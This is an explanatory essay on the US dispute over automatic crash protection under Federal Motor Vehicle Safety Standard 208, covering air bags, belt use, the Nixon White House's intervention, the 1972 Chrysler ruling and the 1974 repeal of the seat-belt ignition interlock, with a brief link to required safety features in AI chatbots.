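# The passive restraint dispute and what it suggests for required safety features in AI products

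## Seat belts, air bags and Standard 208: the background

The passive restraint dispute was a fight over United States car safety rules that ran from 1969 to 1991. The question was whether a new car must protect the people inside it even if they do nothing to protect themselves. In practice that usually meant air bags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that writes and enforces vehicle safety standards, pressed for such protection, dropped it and took it up again as administrations changed. Most carmakers resisted, auto insurers came to support it, and a president, Congress and the Supreme Court all stepped in. The rule in dispute was Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 208 (Standard 208), on occupant crash protection.

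*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) reconstructs the early years from government files, hearings and interviews. Albaum, who does not claim to be neutral, was an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for air bags, and he sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the insurers' research body.

### The second collision

A crash that injures someone consists of two collisions. In the first, the car hits something and stops. In the second, about 40 milliseconds later, the people inside, still moving at the car's old speed, hit the steering wheel, the dashboard, the windshield or the ground outside. Two public health physicians, William Haddon and James Goddard, may have coined the term "second collision" around 1962. The idea moved attention from the driver to the car, because although a carmaker cannot keep a driver from hitting a tree, it does decide what the driver's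 head hits next.

The harm in a crash depends largely on how far the body travels while it stops. Going from 30 miles per hour to rest over 60 centimetres means an average deceleration of about 15 times gravity. If a hard dashboard stops the body in 3 centimetres, the average is about 300 times gravity. A good restraint therefore starts slowing the body early, and it spreads the force over parts that can bear it.

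A lap belt holds the hips to the seat and keeps the occupant in the car. An ejected occupant is nearly four times as likely to die, all else being equal, according to *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a NHTSA evaluation of the agency's own standards. In a head-on crash, though, the upper body folds over the belt, the head can still strike the interior, and the belt can ride up from the pelvis into the abdomen. Kahane reports that lap belts in the rear seats of cars reduced deaths by 76 percent in rollovers but did not reduce them in frontal crashes.

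Adding a shoulder strap fixes most of this. A lap-and-shoulder belt ties the occupant to the car's structure, so the person slows down with the car while its front end crumples, which engineers call ride-down. The webbing also stretches a little. NHTSA credits belts with cutting the risk of death in passenger cars by 45 percent, a figure that the review *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2025) repeats.

In an air bag system, a sensor detects the impact, gas fills a cushion folded into the steering wheel or instrument panel, and the occupant runs into the cushion. All of this has to happen within those 40 milliseconds. A 1968 design by engineers from Ford and the parts supplier Eaton, Yale and Towne allowed 20 milliseconds for the sensor. The cushion also spreads the force over far more of the body than a belt does. In 1969 NHTSA estimated, from limited test data, that a 200-pound man would suffer minor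 to moderate injuries at about 40 times gravity in a lap-and-shoulder belt and at about 80 times gravity with an air bag.

A frontal air bag helps little in a rollover. It inflates once, for an impact from the front, and then deflates. A rolling car hits the ground several times from several directions, and the main danger is ejection through a door or window that the bag does not cover. Eaton, which had good reason to promote its air bag, told Haddon in 1968 that occupants would still need lap belts for rollovers and for impacts that were not head-on. (Curtain-type bags for rollovers came decades later, under a different standard.) Carmakers could therefore say, correctly, that an air bag was no substitute for a belt. Supporters of air bags replied that most crashes were not rollovers and that most people were not wearing belts.

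### The 1966 Act

American road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1960 to 53,000 in 1966. The traffic safety establishment had long blamed drivers, and the industry had long believed that safety was bad for business. Ford built its 1956 sales campaign around safety equipment, but Chevrolet outsold it by a wide margin early in that model year, and many in Detroit concluded that "safety does not sell". Some Ford executives thought sales would have been lower without the campaign, but their view did not prevail.

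Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and the company's president later apologised to him before a Senate subcommittee. Both houses passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously, and President Johnson signed it on September 9, 1966.

The Act required the government to issue safety standards for new vehicles and displaced state standards that were inconsistent with them. The agency now called NHTSA, which had another name until 1970, took on the job with Haddon as its first head. Each standard had to meet a need for safety, be practicable and set objective criteria. The House committee took practicability to cover both technical ability and economic factors. The Senate committee called safety the "overriding consideration" but expected the government to weigh cost, feasibility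 and lead time too. In practice, objective criteria came to mean tests with repeatable results. Carmakers later went to court over practicability and objectivity, and won on objectivity.

The Act gave the government no power over the behaviour of people in the car. Congress left that to the states, and a companion law only threatened to withhold some federal highway money from states without an approved safety programme. It was also unclear whether the government could require devices that nobody had finished developing. Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, describe NHTSA as an agency that Congress empowered to force the development of vehicle safety technology. Albaum found no clear encouragement of technology forcing in the committee reports, and no preference for automatic devices, although supporters of the bill favoured both. In 1972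 a federal appeals court read the same history in the agency's favour, which gave the boldest part of NHTSA's programme its first firm legal footing.

### Active and passive, design and performance

An active restraint works only if the occupant does something, such as buckling an ordinary seat belt. A passive restraint, which regulators later called an automatic one, works without any action by the occupant, as an air bag does. Haddon and Goddard took the distinction from public health, where, they argued, measures that need the public's continued cooperation had consistently done worse than measures that do not. In 1967 Haddon gave a Senate committee two examples of measures that don't need such cooperation, the pasteurisation of milk and the chlorination of water.

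In 1971 NHTSA defined a passive system as one that requires no action from occupants beyond what they would have taken without it. Under that definition, a belt that wraps around the occupant as the door closes can count as passive, since everyone closes the door anyway.

The Act also called for performance standards, which set a required result and let the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. For example, a standard might require that the forces on a front-seat dummy stay below stated limits when the car hits a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour. A design standard instead specifies the device, such as a lap belt at every seat. Carmakers had asked for performance standards as early as 1959, and the Senate committee liked them because manufacturers could compete to find the best solution.

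Yet the first Standard 208 was a design standard. Congress had given Haddon until January 31, 1967 to issue an initial set of rules and told him to base them on existing ones. Those were mainly the specifications the government used to buy its own cars, and they named equipment. NHTSA acknowledged that the standard was a design standard and explained that medical and engineering research did not yet show how to write an occupant restraint rule in terms of forces on the body, without mentioning belts.

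### Belts that few people wore

Carmakers had fitted front lap belts as standard since the beginning of 1964, when about half the states already had laws on them. From January 1, 1968, Standard 208 required lap belts at every seat of a new passenger car, and shoulder belts in the outer front seats wherever a lap belt alone could not keep a test dummy from hitting the frame above the windshield.

The belts protected the people who wore them. This is hard to show because careful drivers buckle up and also have milder crashes. Kahane accounts for this with double-pair comparison, which compares the deaths of two people riding in the same car. He used fatal crashes between 1975 and 1985 involving cars of model years 1956 to 1973 that carried a driver and a front passenger. Where neither wore a belt, 18,990 drivers and 20,707 passengers died, a ratio of 0.917. Where only the driver wore a lap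 belt, 177 drivers and 274 passengers died, a ratio of 0.646. The deaths of unbelted passengers indicate how severe the crashes were, so the belt cut the driver's risk of death by 1 − 0.646/0.917, or 30 percent. The average over all such comparisons, including those for passengers, is 27 percent. The belted groups are small, but the estimates for drivers are similar whichever passengers are used for comparison.

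Few people wore them, however. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety unobtrusively watched more than 4,000 drivers of 1968 to 1971 cars and found 16 percent wearing lap belts in large metropolitan areas and 9 percent in small cities. The institute favoured air bags, but other sources also found low use. NHTSA reported in 1969 that a third of motorists with lap belts claimed to wear them, but visual checks found that a fifth did. Ford, which was arguing for belts over air bags, put the figure at 30 percent.

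Shoulder belt use was even lower, about 4 percent in 1970 by NHTSA's estimate. In most cars the shoulder belt was a separate strap with its own buckle, and people found it awkward.

Persuasion did little to increase belt use. In another institute study, half of the 13,000 subscribers to a cable television network saw belt messages in prime time, as often as a major advertising campaign would run, and the other half saw none. Belt use did not differ significantly between the two groups.

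The agency's problem was that few drivers wore seat belts. A belt that cuts the risk of death by 27 percent prevents only about 4 percent of driver deaths if 16 percent of drivers wear it, and about 2.5 percent if 9 percent do. The true figures were probably lower, because the people who buckled up had milder crashes. A device that worked for everybody could prevent more deaths even if it protected each person much less well than a belt.

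The alternative was to get more people to buckle up, which carmakers eventually preferred. But Douglas Toms, who ran NHTSA in 1970, did not believe that any state legislature would require belt use, and none did for more than a decade.

### Standard 208 from 1967 to 2000

*Regulatory History of Automatic Crash Protection in FMVSS 208* (Kratzke, 1995) traces the standard from a requirement for seat belts in 1968 to a requirement for air bags in all cars and light trucks by 1998.

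| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1967 | NHTSA issues the first Standard 208, which requires seat belts |
| January 1968 | The standard takes effect for new passenger cars |
| July 1969 | NHTSA gives notice of a possible rule on inflatable restraints |
| November 1970 | NHTSA issues the first rule that requires passive restraints |
| February 1972 | NHTSA moves the deadline to August 1975 and accepts belts with an ignition interlock until then |
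| December 1972 | A federal appeals court upholds the passive restraint requirement but rejects the test dummy |
| September 1973 | The interlock requirement takes effect: the engine will not start until front occupants buckle up |
| October 1974 | Congress ends the interlock requirement |
| December 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman chooses a trial of air bags over a mandate |
| June 1977 | Secretary Brock Adams orders passive restraints, with a phase-in from the 1982 model year |
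| October 1981 | NHTSA rescinds the 1977 rule before it takes effect |
| June 1983 | The Supreme Court rules against the rescission in the *State Farm* case |
| July 1984 | Secretary Elizabeth Dole orders automatic protection, with a phase-in from 1986 to 1989 |
| December 1991 | Congress requires air bags |
| March 1997 | NHTSA relaxes a crash test so that makers can fit less forceful air bags |
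| September 1997 | The air bag requirement covers all new cars |
| September 1998 | The air bag requirement covers all new light trucks |
| May 2000 | NHTSA requires "advanced" air bags, which stay off or inflate gently if a small child is in the seat |

This history matters again because laws of 2025 and 2026 require providers of some AI products, particularly chatbots, to build in protective features. These features take three forms, all of which cars have had. A reminder gives the user information and leaves the choice to them. Examples are the buzzer for an unfastened belt and a notice that the user is talking to a machine. A gate withholds the product, or some function of it, until the user does or proves something, as the ignition interlock did and an age check does. A default protection is on for everyone from the start and needs no action by the user. Examples are the air bag and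 a chatbot's built-in response to talk of suicide, such as the number of a crisis line.

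## The first passive restraint rule, 1969–1972

In July 1969 NHTSA gave notice that it might require "inflatable occupant restraint systems", or passive devices that protected people comparably, no later than January 1972. Naming a product first was awkward for an agency that was supposed to write performance standards. John Volpe, the Secretary of Transportation, had doubted the technology until that spring. According to Albaum, who relies here on a former NHTSA official, the staff scheduled a presentation with crash films for a time when Volpe would be in the room, and he became a supporter.

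The agency issued its formal proposal in May 1970, under Douglas Toms. It would have required passive protection in frontal, side and rollover crashes for every seat in new cars from January 1973. The agency wrote that any avoidable delay would be "unconscionable". By then Toms was careful to say "passive restraints" rather than "air bags". The November 1970 rule extended the deadline by six months for front seats and eighteen months for rear seats. It also dropped the seat belt requirement, because the agency judged that too few people wore belts to justify the cost. Every carmaker asked NHTSA to reconsider.

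NHTSA answered on March 10, 1971 with a fuller rule in two steps. From August 15, 1973, a maker could either provide complete passive protection at once or start with front-seat protection in a head-on crash at 30 miles per hour, plus lap belts at every seat and a warning for unbelted people in front. From August 15, 1975, every car had to provide complete protection. That meant all seats, and four kinds of test:

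- a head-on crash into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour
- a crash into the barrier at an angle of up to 30 degrees
- a blow from the side by a barrier moving at 20 miles per hour
- a rollover at 30 miles per hour, during which no part of the test dummies could leave the car

Whether a car passed depended on measurements from instruments inside the dummies. The Sixth Circuit appeals court later reviewed the rule in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), which lists the limits. Chest deceleration could not exceed 60 times gravity, except for very short peaks, and the load on the upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds. An index for the head, computed from the strength and duration of the blows, could not exceed 1,000.

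The rule did not require an air bag. The carmakers argued that it still amounted to an air bag mandate, and the judges found nothing in the record to contradict them. Another appeals court, in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979), described the rule as a performance standard. Volkswagen's experience supports that description. By October 1973, the company claimed that it could meet every requirement except the side test with an automatic shoulder belt and a padded knee bolster.

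### The carmakers' objections

Carmakers did not oppose passive restraints at first, but they questioned whether the technology was ready. At a public meeting in August 1969, General Motors told NHTSA that a totally passive system offered "the greatest promise for increased occupant protection". Its president, Edward Cole, disliked seat belts and put money into air bags, which the company called air cushions. But in May 1970 Cole could not say when General Motors would have a system fit for volume production, and he warned against fitting air bags to all cars in the same year. Ford called the device "still in its infancy".

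One concern was the sensor, which had to trigger the air bag in every serious crash and at no other time. Ford's chief body engineer, Stuart Frey, wanted reliability comparable to that of spacecraft. He had seen an air bag fail outside the 1969 meeting, when he pushed a button to demonstrate it to reporters and nothing happened. General Motors argued that only long trials of large numbers of production units could settle the question. NHTSA replied that no bag had gone off by accident in road tests, and that drivers had kept control when testers set one off without a crash. But few cars on the road had air bags, so neither side had much evidence.

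The most serious objection concerned children. An air bag is harmless to someone who meets it fully inflated, but it hits a child standing at the dashboard while it is still inflating. General Motors reported in 1969 that a bag had thrown back a dummy of a six-year-old with lethal force. Ford found in its tests that a standing child's head might suffer impacts in the fatal range. Researchers at Wayne State University, working for General Motors, then fired air bags at baboons tied out of position and showed that the bags could injure or kill. By May 1972 General Motors engineers had better results with dummies of three-year-olds, after they slowed the inflation, used porous fabric and made the bag unroll from low on the instrument panel. NHTSA took such results to mean that the problem was solved. In the 1990s passenger air bags killed children in low-speed crashes, in much the way the carmakers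 had described.

General Motors, the company most sympathetic to the rule, petitioned in April 1971 for better specifications for the test dummy and removal of the rollover test, because neither gave repeatable results. Chrysler said that it could not meet the rule's deadlines and did not know when it could.

Ford argued in an advertisement that air bags were at best as good as belts that people wore, and that it could not test them properly on all its models by August 1973. The advertisement ran in the *Washington Post* on June 21, 1971, and in national magazines. Ford also raised the problems of children, repeated impacts and bags that went off by accident, and mentioned a cheaper idea, a car that would not start until its occupants had buckled up. NHTSA's Office of Crashworthiness answered within three days. It said that tests showed air bags were safer than belts, that engineers had solutions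 for people out of position, and that the other two problems were insignificant. It added that the sensors' manufacturers were satisfied with them.

Ford was closer to the truth on the main comparison. NHTSA's 2001 analysis found that air bags alone cut driver deaths by 14 percent across all types of crash, compared with the 45 percent it credits to belts. But the agency had the stronger policy argument in 1971, because Ford's advertisement compared the air bag with a belt in use, and few drivers wore belts.

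### The White House steps in

On April 27, 1971, Henry Ford II, Ford's chairman, and Lee Iacocca, its president, met President Nixon and his domestic adviser, John Ehrlichman, in the Oval Office. Nixon taped the conversation. Archivists later transcribed it under a court order in a lawsuit against General Motors, according to the Nixon Library's *Automobile Safety and Air Bag Transcript*.

The transcript, reproduced on the website of Frontline's television documentary *Rollover*, shows a friendly hearing. Nixon called his own views "extremely pro-business" and thought the safety problems "greatly exaggerated". Henry Ford said he did not want anybody to feel that the company was going over their heads, then complained that the rules on safety, emissions and bumpers would add between $100 and perhaps $800 to the price of a car by 1975. Iacocca said that Ford had finished designing its 1973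 cars, that nobody in the government would talk to him about costs, and that Japanese carmakers were waiting to profit. Nixon promised to look into "the air bag thing".

Ehrlichman called Volpe three days later and told him that the President wanted the order suspended. Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002) gives excerpts from the call and from the memos that followed. Volpe predicted "an avalanche" of protest in the newspapers. Ehrlichman answered that the carmakers were "basically our friends" and that Nixon was willing to accept the criticism. Volpe thought the decision was a mistake but said he would comply.

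Ehrlichman testified in 1994, in a Pennsylvania suit against General Motors, that Nixon had told him to order Volpe to stop the air bag regulations. He said Volpe had objected strenuously and insisted on hearing the order from the President in person. Documents from the time show Volpe as more compliant. In a handwritten letter of May 12, he promised to carry out Nixon's wishes in the "least politically damaging manner" and suggested a date in June for repealing or drastically changing the rule. But he also asked to argue his case first and advised Nixon to talk to Cole. Volpe got his meeting with Nixon, who did not change his decision.

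Ehrlichman also testified that Nixon wanted his aide Charles Colson to ask the companies for a political contribution. In his surviving May 17 memo to Colson, Ehrlichman asked him to make clear to Ford and General Motors that the President had personally ordered the result, but did not mention money.

Volpe saved the principle of requiring passive restraints. In August, Peter Flanigan, the White House aide who handled the matter, told Nixon he could either withdraw the rule or change it until the big manufacturers could accept it. Nixon chose to change it. The draft delayed the requirement to the 1977 model year, but Nixon agreed to 1976 at Volpe's request. Flanigan assured Nixon that the heads of all four American carmakers found the revised rule "entirely acceptable", though for political purposes they would say in public that they had wanted a later date.

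NHTSA published the proposal on October 1, 1971 and made it final in February 1972. The rule kept the August 1975 deadline for complete protection. For the two years before that, when front seats were to have had passive protection, manufacturers could now install seat belts with an ignition interlock instead. The agency cited no research on whether interlocks worked, because there was none. A year earlier, it had rejected them as inconvenient and possibly unsafe. Toms later said the change gave manufacturers the delay they wanted while doing something that seemed likely to raise belt use.

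### Where the interlock came from

Ralph Nader and Representative John Moss of California later said that Ehrlichman had ordered NHTSA to accept the interlock after the Ford visit. Their sources were people inside the agency, and opponents of the device cited the story when Congress turned against it in 1974.

The record does not support this claim. It shows that Nixon ordered the rule stopped, that his aides then negotiated new terms with the industry, and that the interlock was among those terms. Albaum found no direct evidence that the White House suggested the interlock. Neither Ford executive mentions it in the intelligible parts of the tape, and Nader's interview with Toms, which Nader cited as proof, concerns only the delay. Ford pressed hardest for the interlock, but Peugeot, Renault, a Japanese belt maker and the American belt manufacturers' association had all proposed it to NHTSA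 in 1970.

Albaum thinks the interlock most likely came up as a means of delay during the talks between Volpe's department and the carmakers. A memo from Volpe to Flanigan on August 31 fits this. Volpe wrote that Ford and Chrysler expected to prove that belts with interlocks would save as many lives as passive restraints, so that the need for air bags would eventually "fully disappear". His department did not believe this, and he hoped that General Motors' upcoming sales of air bags would create demand for them. So both sides accepted the interlock as a stopgap, though they expected different outcomes. The memo never entered the public docket, and when Nader sued for the papers on White House contacts, a judge denied his request in January 1972.

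### Chrysler v. Department of Transportation

Volpe had thought the delay would make the industry's lawsuit moot, but Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and an association of importers continued it. General Motors stayed out. On December 5, 1972, three judges of the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Michigan, upheld the agency on almost everything.

The carmakers first argued that the 1966 Act let NHTSA require only devices already developed to the point of installation, which would have ended the programme. All three judges rejected this. They reasoned that the House committee had expected the agency to weigh technical ability, which would be unnecessary if it could require only finished devices. They also noted that the industry's trade association had asked Congress in 1966 to tie standards to the normal pace of innovation and model changes, and Congress had declined. NHTSA could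 therefore issue technology-forcing rules, which compel makers to spend more on safety development than they otherwise would.

The agency could not use this power to demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. If a device proved unready as the deadline approached, the agency should consider delaying, changing or abandoning the requirement. But the judges thought this rule practicable. Engineers had solved or were working on many of the problems raised in the carmakers' briefs, and the judges pointed to General Motors' plan, announced in 1970, to make air bags standard on its 1975 models. That plan was weaker evidence than it looked, because by February 1972 General Motors had cut it to an experimental system in up to 1,000 cars of the 1973 model year, as the judges noted in a footnote.

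The judges declined to decide whether belts or air bags were better. Each protected better in some crashes, and since few people wore belts, the agency was entitled to choose passive restraints.

NHTSA lost on the issue of the test dummy. The Act required standards to be stated in objective terms, and two of the three judges took this to mean that a test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions, and that instruments rather than opinions must decide the outcome. The rule specified a dummy from a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers, J963. J963 allowed a neck of any stiffness, and the neck affects the forces recorded in the head. The specifications for the chest and the head padding were also loose. Two laboratories could each build a dummy that met the specifications, crash identical cars and get different results. A manufacturer whose car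 failed faced penalties of up to $1,000 per vehicle.

The agency had little defence, since it had never claimed that the dummy was fully objective, only that it was the best available. The engineers' subcommittee had said that J963 could serve only as a guide. NHTSA offered not to hold a failed test against a manufacturer if it concluded that differences between dummies explained the failure. The judges called this illusory because it replaced a measurement with the agency's opinion. They held that the agency could require a carmaker to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for measuring it at the same time. The definition of objectivity they used to reject the rule came from comments by the Center for Auto Safety, a group that Nader had helped to start, which had criticised the dummy two years before it defended the standard in court.

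Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He argued that the Act distinguished safety standards from the methods of testing compliance, and required only the standards to be objective. He took "objective" to mean measurable, and a limit of 60 times gravity on the chest is measurable regardless of the quality of the test dummies. He also saw no reason Congress would let NHTSA force the industry to develop air bags but not the dummies to test them with, since the two would naturally advance together. In his view, the agency only had to give manufacturers a complete specification a reasonable time before the rule took effect. He wrote that requiring a finished test before the agency could act got the order backwards and would postpone a promising safety device indefinitely.

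Miller's reading suits the early years of a new technology, when nobody yet knows how to design a good test. The majority's reading protects a company that must commit its factories to a particular test years in advance. The majority's reading is hard to fault on the facts of 1972, because General Motors had already sent NHTSA suggested improvements to the dummy, so a better specification was within reach.

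The court struck out the paragraph that prescribed the test dummy and left the rest of the standard in place. It told NHTSA to write a dummy specification that would give comparable results in different laboratories, and to delay the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after that. It also told the agency to keep the rule from eliminating convertibles, since a car with a cloth roof could not keep a dummy inside during a rollover.

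NHTSA did not appeal, although Miller had given it an argument to take to the Supreme Court. Its leadership was changing, as Nixon sent Volpe to Italy as ambassador after the 1972 election and Toms gave notice. NHTSA told Senator Warren Magnuson that the test dummy had become its "principal focus". In April 1973 it proposed the Hybrid II, a dummy that General Motors had developed with Alderson Research Laboratories, and it adopted the dummy on August 1. Supplying the missing test instrument had taken eight months, but no cars had to have passive restraints until the 1987 model year.

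### Would a smaller demand have worked?

Albaum suggests that NHTSA may have asked for too much at the start, but concludes that nobody will ever know whether a more modest proposal would have won the industry's cooperation. The 1970 comments give his suggestion some support. Eaton, the air bag supplier with the most to gain, wanted the agency to concentrate on frontal crashes, which caused most of the deaths. General Motors offered to make air bags standard by the 1975 model year and asked NHTSA to drop the rollover and angled tests. Renault thought it could protect front passengers by January 1974, and Volkswagen and the Japanese makers thought they could do so a year later. These car makers expected to comply, but NHTSA responded with requirements for rear seats and rollovers that nobody knew how to satisfy.

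This account fits Ford and Chrysler less well. The first step of the March 1971 rule was already modest, covering only front seats and head-on crashes, yet Ford still went to the President and Chrysler to court. By that August, if Volpe understood them correctly, both companies hoped to be rid of the air bag altogether. A smaller demand would probably have kept General Motors on NHTSA's side for longer, which mattered because it was the largest carmaker and the judges relied on its plans. But it would not have saved the rule in court, since even a single frontal test needed a test dummy.

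NHTSA could also have phased in the requirement. In June 1970 Lowell Dodge, director of the Center for Auto Safety, suggested starting with government cars and a minimum share of each maker's output. Enough air bags would then have been on the road to settle the arguments about sensors, and perhaps to reveal the danger to children, before every car had to have one. Cole had also objected to equipping every car in a single model year. NHTSA kept a single date for all passenger cars.

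## The seat-belt ignition interlock, 1973–1974

Two milder measures had failed by the time the interlock reached drivers in the autumn of 1973. Television messages made no measurable difference to belt use in the insurers' cable trial. The second measure was a warning light and buzzer, required from January 1, 1972, in new cars without passive restraints. They ran for at least a minute if the car went into gear while the driver or the right front passenger was unbelted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety observed 5,600 cars of the 1972 model year, about half of them with the system. According to Albaum, 18 percent of drivers with the buzzer wore belts, compared with 16 percent of those without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

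The buzzer stopped once someone buckled the belt or pulled it out of its reel, even if the belt was not around a person. A driver could easily silence it permanently by buckling the belt behind the seat or knotting it so that it could not slide back into the reel.

Studies of drivers in cars they did not own, which *Safety Sells* does not mention, found the buzzer more effective. *Increased Seat Belt Use as a Result of Improved Seat Belt Systems* (1974) followed employees of the Automobile Club of Southern California in fleet cars and concluded that the buzzer would get about a third of those who did not use lap belts to wear them on most trips. In an NHTSA-funded study of rental cars, drivers buckled up on 23 percent of trips without a warning system and on about half of trips with one. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of devices meant to raise belt use,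 attributed the disagreement partly to ownership, since people are less likely to tamper with a rental car than with their own. A rule for new cars mostly affects people who own them, so the institute's result was the better guide.

### How the device worked

The interlock closed the buzzer's loophole by checking the order of events. The central requirement, quoted in *FMVSS Interpretation* (Carter, 1972), a NHTSA letter to General Motors, was that the belt had to be "operated after the occupant is seated". Standard 208 accepted the interlock in place of passive restraints in cars built from August 15, 1973, as part of the delay that followed Nixon's 1971 order, and almost every 1974 model had one.

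Each outer front seat had a switch in the cushion that closed under a person's weight. A second switch registered when someone buckled the belt or pulled it more than four inches out of its stowed position. A logic circuit connected these switches to the starter motor. Starting the car went like this:

1. The driver sat down, which closed the seat switch.
2. The driver pulled out or buckled the belt. A belt that was already buckled did not count, so the knot and the belt behind the seat no longer worked.
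3. Anyone in the right front seat did the same.
4. The driver turned the key. If each belt had moved after its seat was occupied, the engine started. Otherwise the starter stayed dead and the light and buzzer came on.

Unbuckling on the road set off the buzzer but did not stop the engine. If the engine stalled, the driver could keep trying to restart it, belted or not, as long as the key did not go back to "off". NHTSA explained in another letter that after that, an unbelted driver could start the car only by operating an override switch in the engine compartment. Some drivers may not have known about the switch. In a telephone survey of 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars, which the Opinion Research Corporation ran for NHTSA, 43 percent said that nobody had instructed them in the use of the belts and that they had not read about it in the manual (Westefeld and Phillips 1975, *Safety Belt Interlock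 System*).

The seat switch responded to weight, so a heavy parcel or bag of groceries on the right front seat counted as an unbelted passenger. The driver had to buckle it in or move it before the car would start. The middle front seat was exempt because NHTSA had dropped the requirement there in June 1973.

If the belt switch did not register, the car would not start even with everyone buckled up. If the seat switch failed, the circuit treated the seat as empty and let the car start with no belts fastened. Unplugging the seat sensor had the same effect, and this was the simplest and most common way to disable the device. *Seat Belt Warning And Ignition Interlock System*, a patent for a competing design, describes these cushion switches as unreliable because they could not withstand repeated opening and closing. The inventor had an alternative to promote, but drivers also commonly reported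 faults.

### The effect on belt use

Belt use rose sharply. The insurers' institute found that 44 percent of 606 city drivers in interlock cars wore both the lap and the shoulder belt, and another 9 percent wore only the lap belt. Among 2,246 drivers of cars with the older buzzer, 8 percent wore both and 19 percent wore only the lap belt.

The carmakers' own figures were higher. General Motors observed 1,715 drivers of 1974 cars around Detroit and found 55 percent wearing shoulder belts, as were 48 percent of 460 right front passengers. Ford found 63 percent of 713 drivers wearing both belts, but it had invited these drivers to come and discuss their new cars during the first two months of the model year, so they had had little time to find and unplug the sensor.

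*Safety Belt Use in Automobiles with Starter Interlock and Buzzer Light Reminder Systems* (Robertson, 1975) compared belt use in cars from three model years at 138 sites in and around six cities. About 59 percent of drivers in 1974 cars wore a belt of some kind, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars with the buzzer. For 1972 cars, the figures were 25 percent with the buzzer and 23 percent without, which agrees with the institute's earlier result.

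The Highway Safety Research Institute at the University of Michigan studied cars that had been in crashes bad enough to need a tow truck, whereas street observers mostly see people who are not about to crash. In three samples of such crashes, occupants of 1974 cars were ten times as likely as those of 1973 cars to be wearing the full lap-and-shoulder belt. The full belt was also better than the 1973 lap belt at preventing injuries that were more than minor.

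The interlock accounts for only part of these differences, because 1974 cars also had a better belt. The shoulder strap was now permanently joined to the lap belt, and it ran on a reel that let the wearer lean forward and locked only in a collision. Anyone who buckled up was therefore wearing the shoulder belt unless they tucked it out of the way. This explains part of the jump in shoulder belt use. The institute's totals for belts of any kind, 53 percent against 27 percent, are a fairer measure of the combined effect of the interlock and the new belt.

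The gains also shrank quickly. Westefeld and Phillips stationed observers at intersections in 19 metropolitan areas and checked the model year of each car against state licence records. In February 1974, 64 percent of front-seat occupants in 1974 cars wore both belts. By October, before the law changed, 41 percent did. *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976), the follow-up study, reported that use in the same cars had fallen to 35 percent by June 1975. Use in 1973 cars stayed below 10 percent throughout, so even after the decline it was far higher in the interlock cars.

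Drivers were learning to get around the interlock. A third of those interviewed had a disabled interlock, and another 13 percent admitted to fooling it at least some of the time, usually by buckling the belt behind their backs, hooking it to the door handle or starting the engine before they sat down. Of those who drove 20,000 miles a year or more, 43 percent had a disabled interlock, compared with 28 percent of those who drove less than 10,000. Still, the interlock got many people to wear belts when advertising had not. Of 1,284 drivers who seldom or never wore a belt in an older car, 52 percent said they wore one in the 1974 car.

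### The revolt

Drivers objected to the interlock from the start of the 1974 model year. By October 19, 1973, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about it and estimated that over 98 percent of them opposed it. The writers found it cumbersome, inconvenient and an infringement on individual rights. Car dealers complained that it deterred buyers. Newspapers reported on drivers stranded by faulty switches, and mechanics helped owners disconnect the device permanently.

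Four hundred letters is not many for a rule that covered every new car, and people who are content with a device tend not to write to the agency about it. Congress heard from many more people. In *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020), Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar who has written on NHTSA's history, says that Congress received more complaints about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", Nixon's removal of the Watergate prosecutor in October 1973. Roos gives no counts, so the comparison is best taken as an impression of how much mail arrived.

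*Auto Seat Belts*, a column by the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, described the kind of irritation that produced such letters. She had just bought a 1974 car and could not move it in or out of the garage without finding and fastening the belt. After two weeks her teenage sons disabled the interlock for her, because the law did not let the dealer do it. She did not object to the dashboard light, which she thought harmless and probably helpful.

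A majority shared Schlafly's view, though a smaller one than the press suggested. The *New York Times* reported in April 1974 that owners "almost universally disliked" the system. In the telephone survey, 59 percent had an unfavourable impression of it and 36 percent a favourable one. Drivers who usually wore both belts favoured it by 54 percent to 41, while 87 percent of those who usually wore neither opposed it.

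### Congress ends the requirement

Representative Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire Republican, took up the complaint on August 12, 1974. During House debate on a bill about the recall of defective cars and school bus safety, he moved to forbid both the interlock requirement and every seat belt warning except a light. His amendment went further than the complaints by requiring any federal rule on occupant restraints, from the 1977 model year, to let carmakers choose belts over passive devices.

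House members told stories about constituents whose cars would not start and spoke about freedom of choice. John Moss, the amendment's strongest opponent, blamed the interlock on the White House and made little effort to save it. He fought for the passive restraint rule instead. The House adopted the amendment 339 to 49.

*Time*, in *Safety* (1974), attributed the vote to the volume and vehemence of constituents' mail. It added that, judging by the debate, few members realised the amendment would also hurt the air bag. But Wyman had told the House that he wanted to spare buyers the $200 to $300 he expected air bags to add to the price of every car.

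The National Safety Council, the Center for Auto Safety, an association of doctors and the insurers all lobbied against the restriction on passive restraints. Allstate, the insurer that campaigned hardest for air bags, bought newspaper advertisements about a doctor who believed air bags had saved him and his wife in a high-speed collision. None of this effort went into defending the interlock. The heads of General Motors and Ford asked for an end to the interlock and other safety and pollution rules to hold down prices.

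Senators James Buckley of New York and Thomas Eagleton of Missouri proposed outlawing interlocks and requiring congressional approval before NHTSA could mandate anything other than belts. The Senate approved the proposal 64 to 21 on September 11, then unanimously withdrew it because it was attached to a highway bill and could not go to conference with the House's vehicle safety bill. Negotiators from both houses nevertheless knew from the vote that the Senate supported the proposal.

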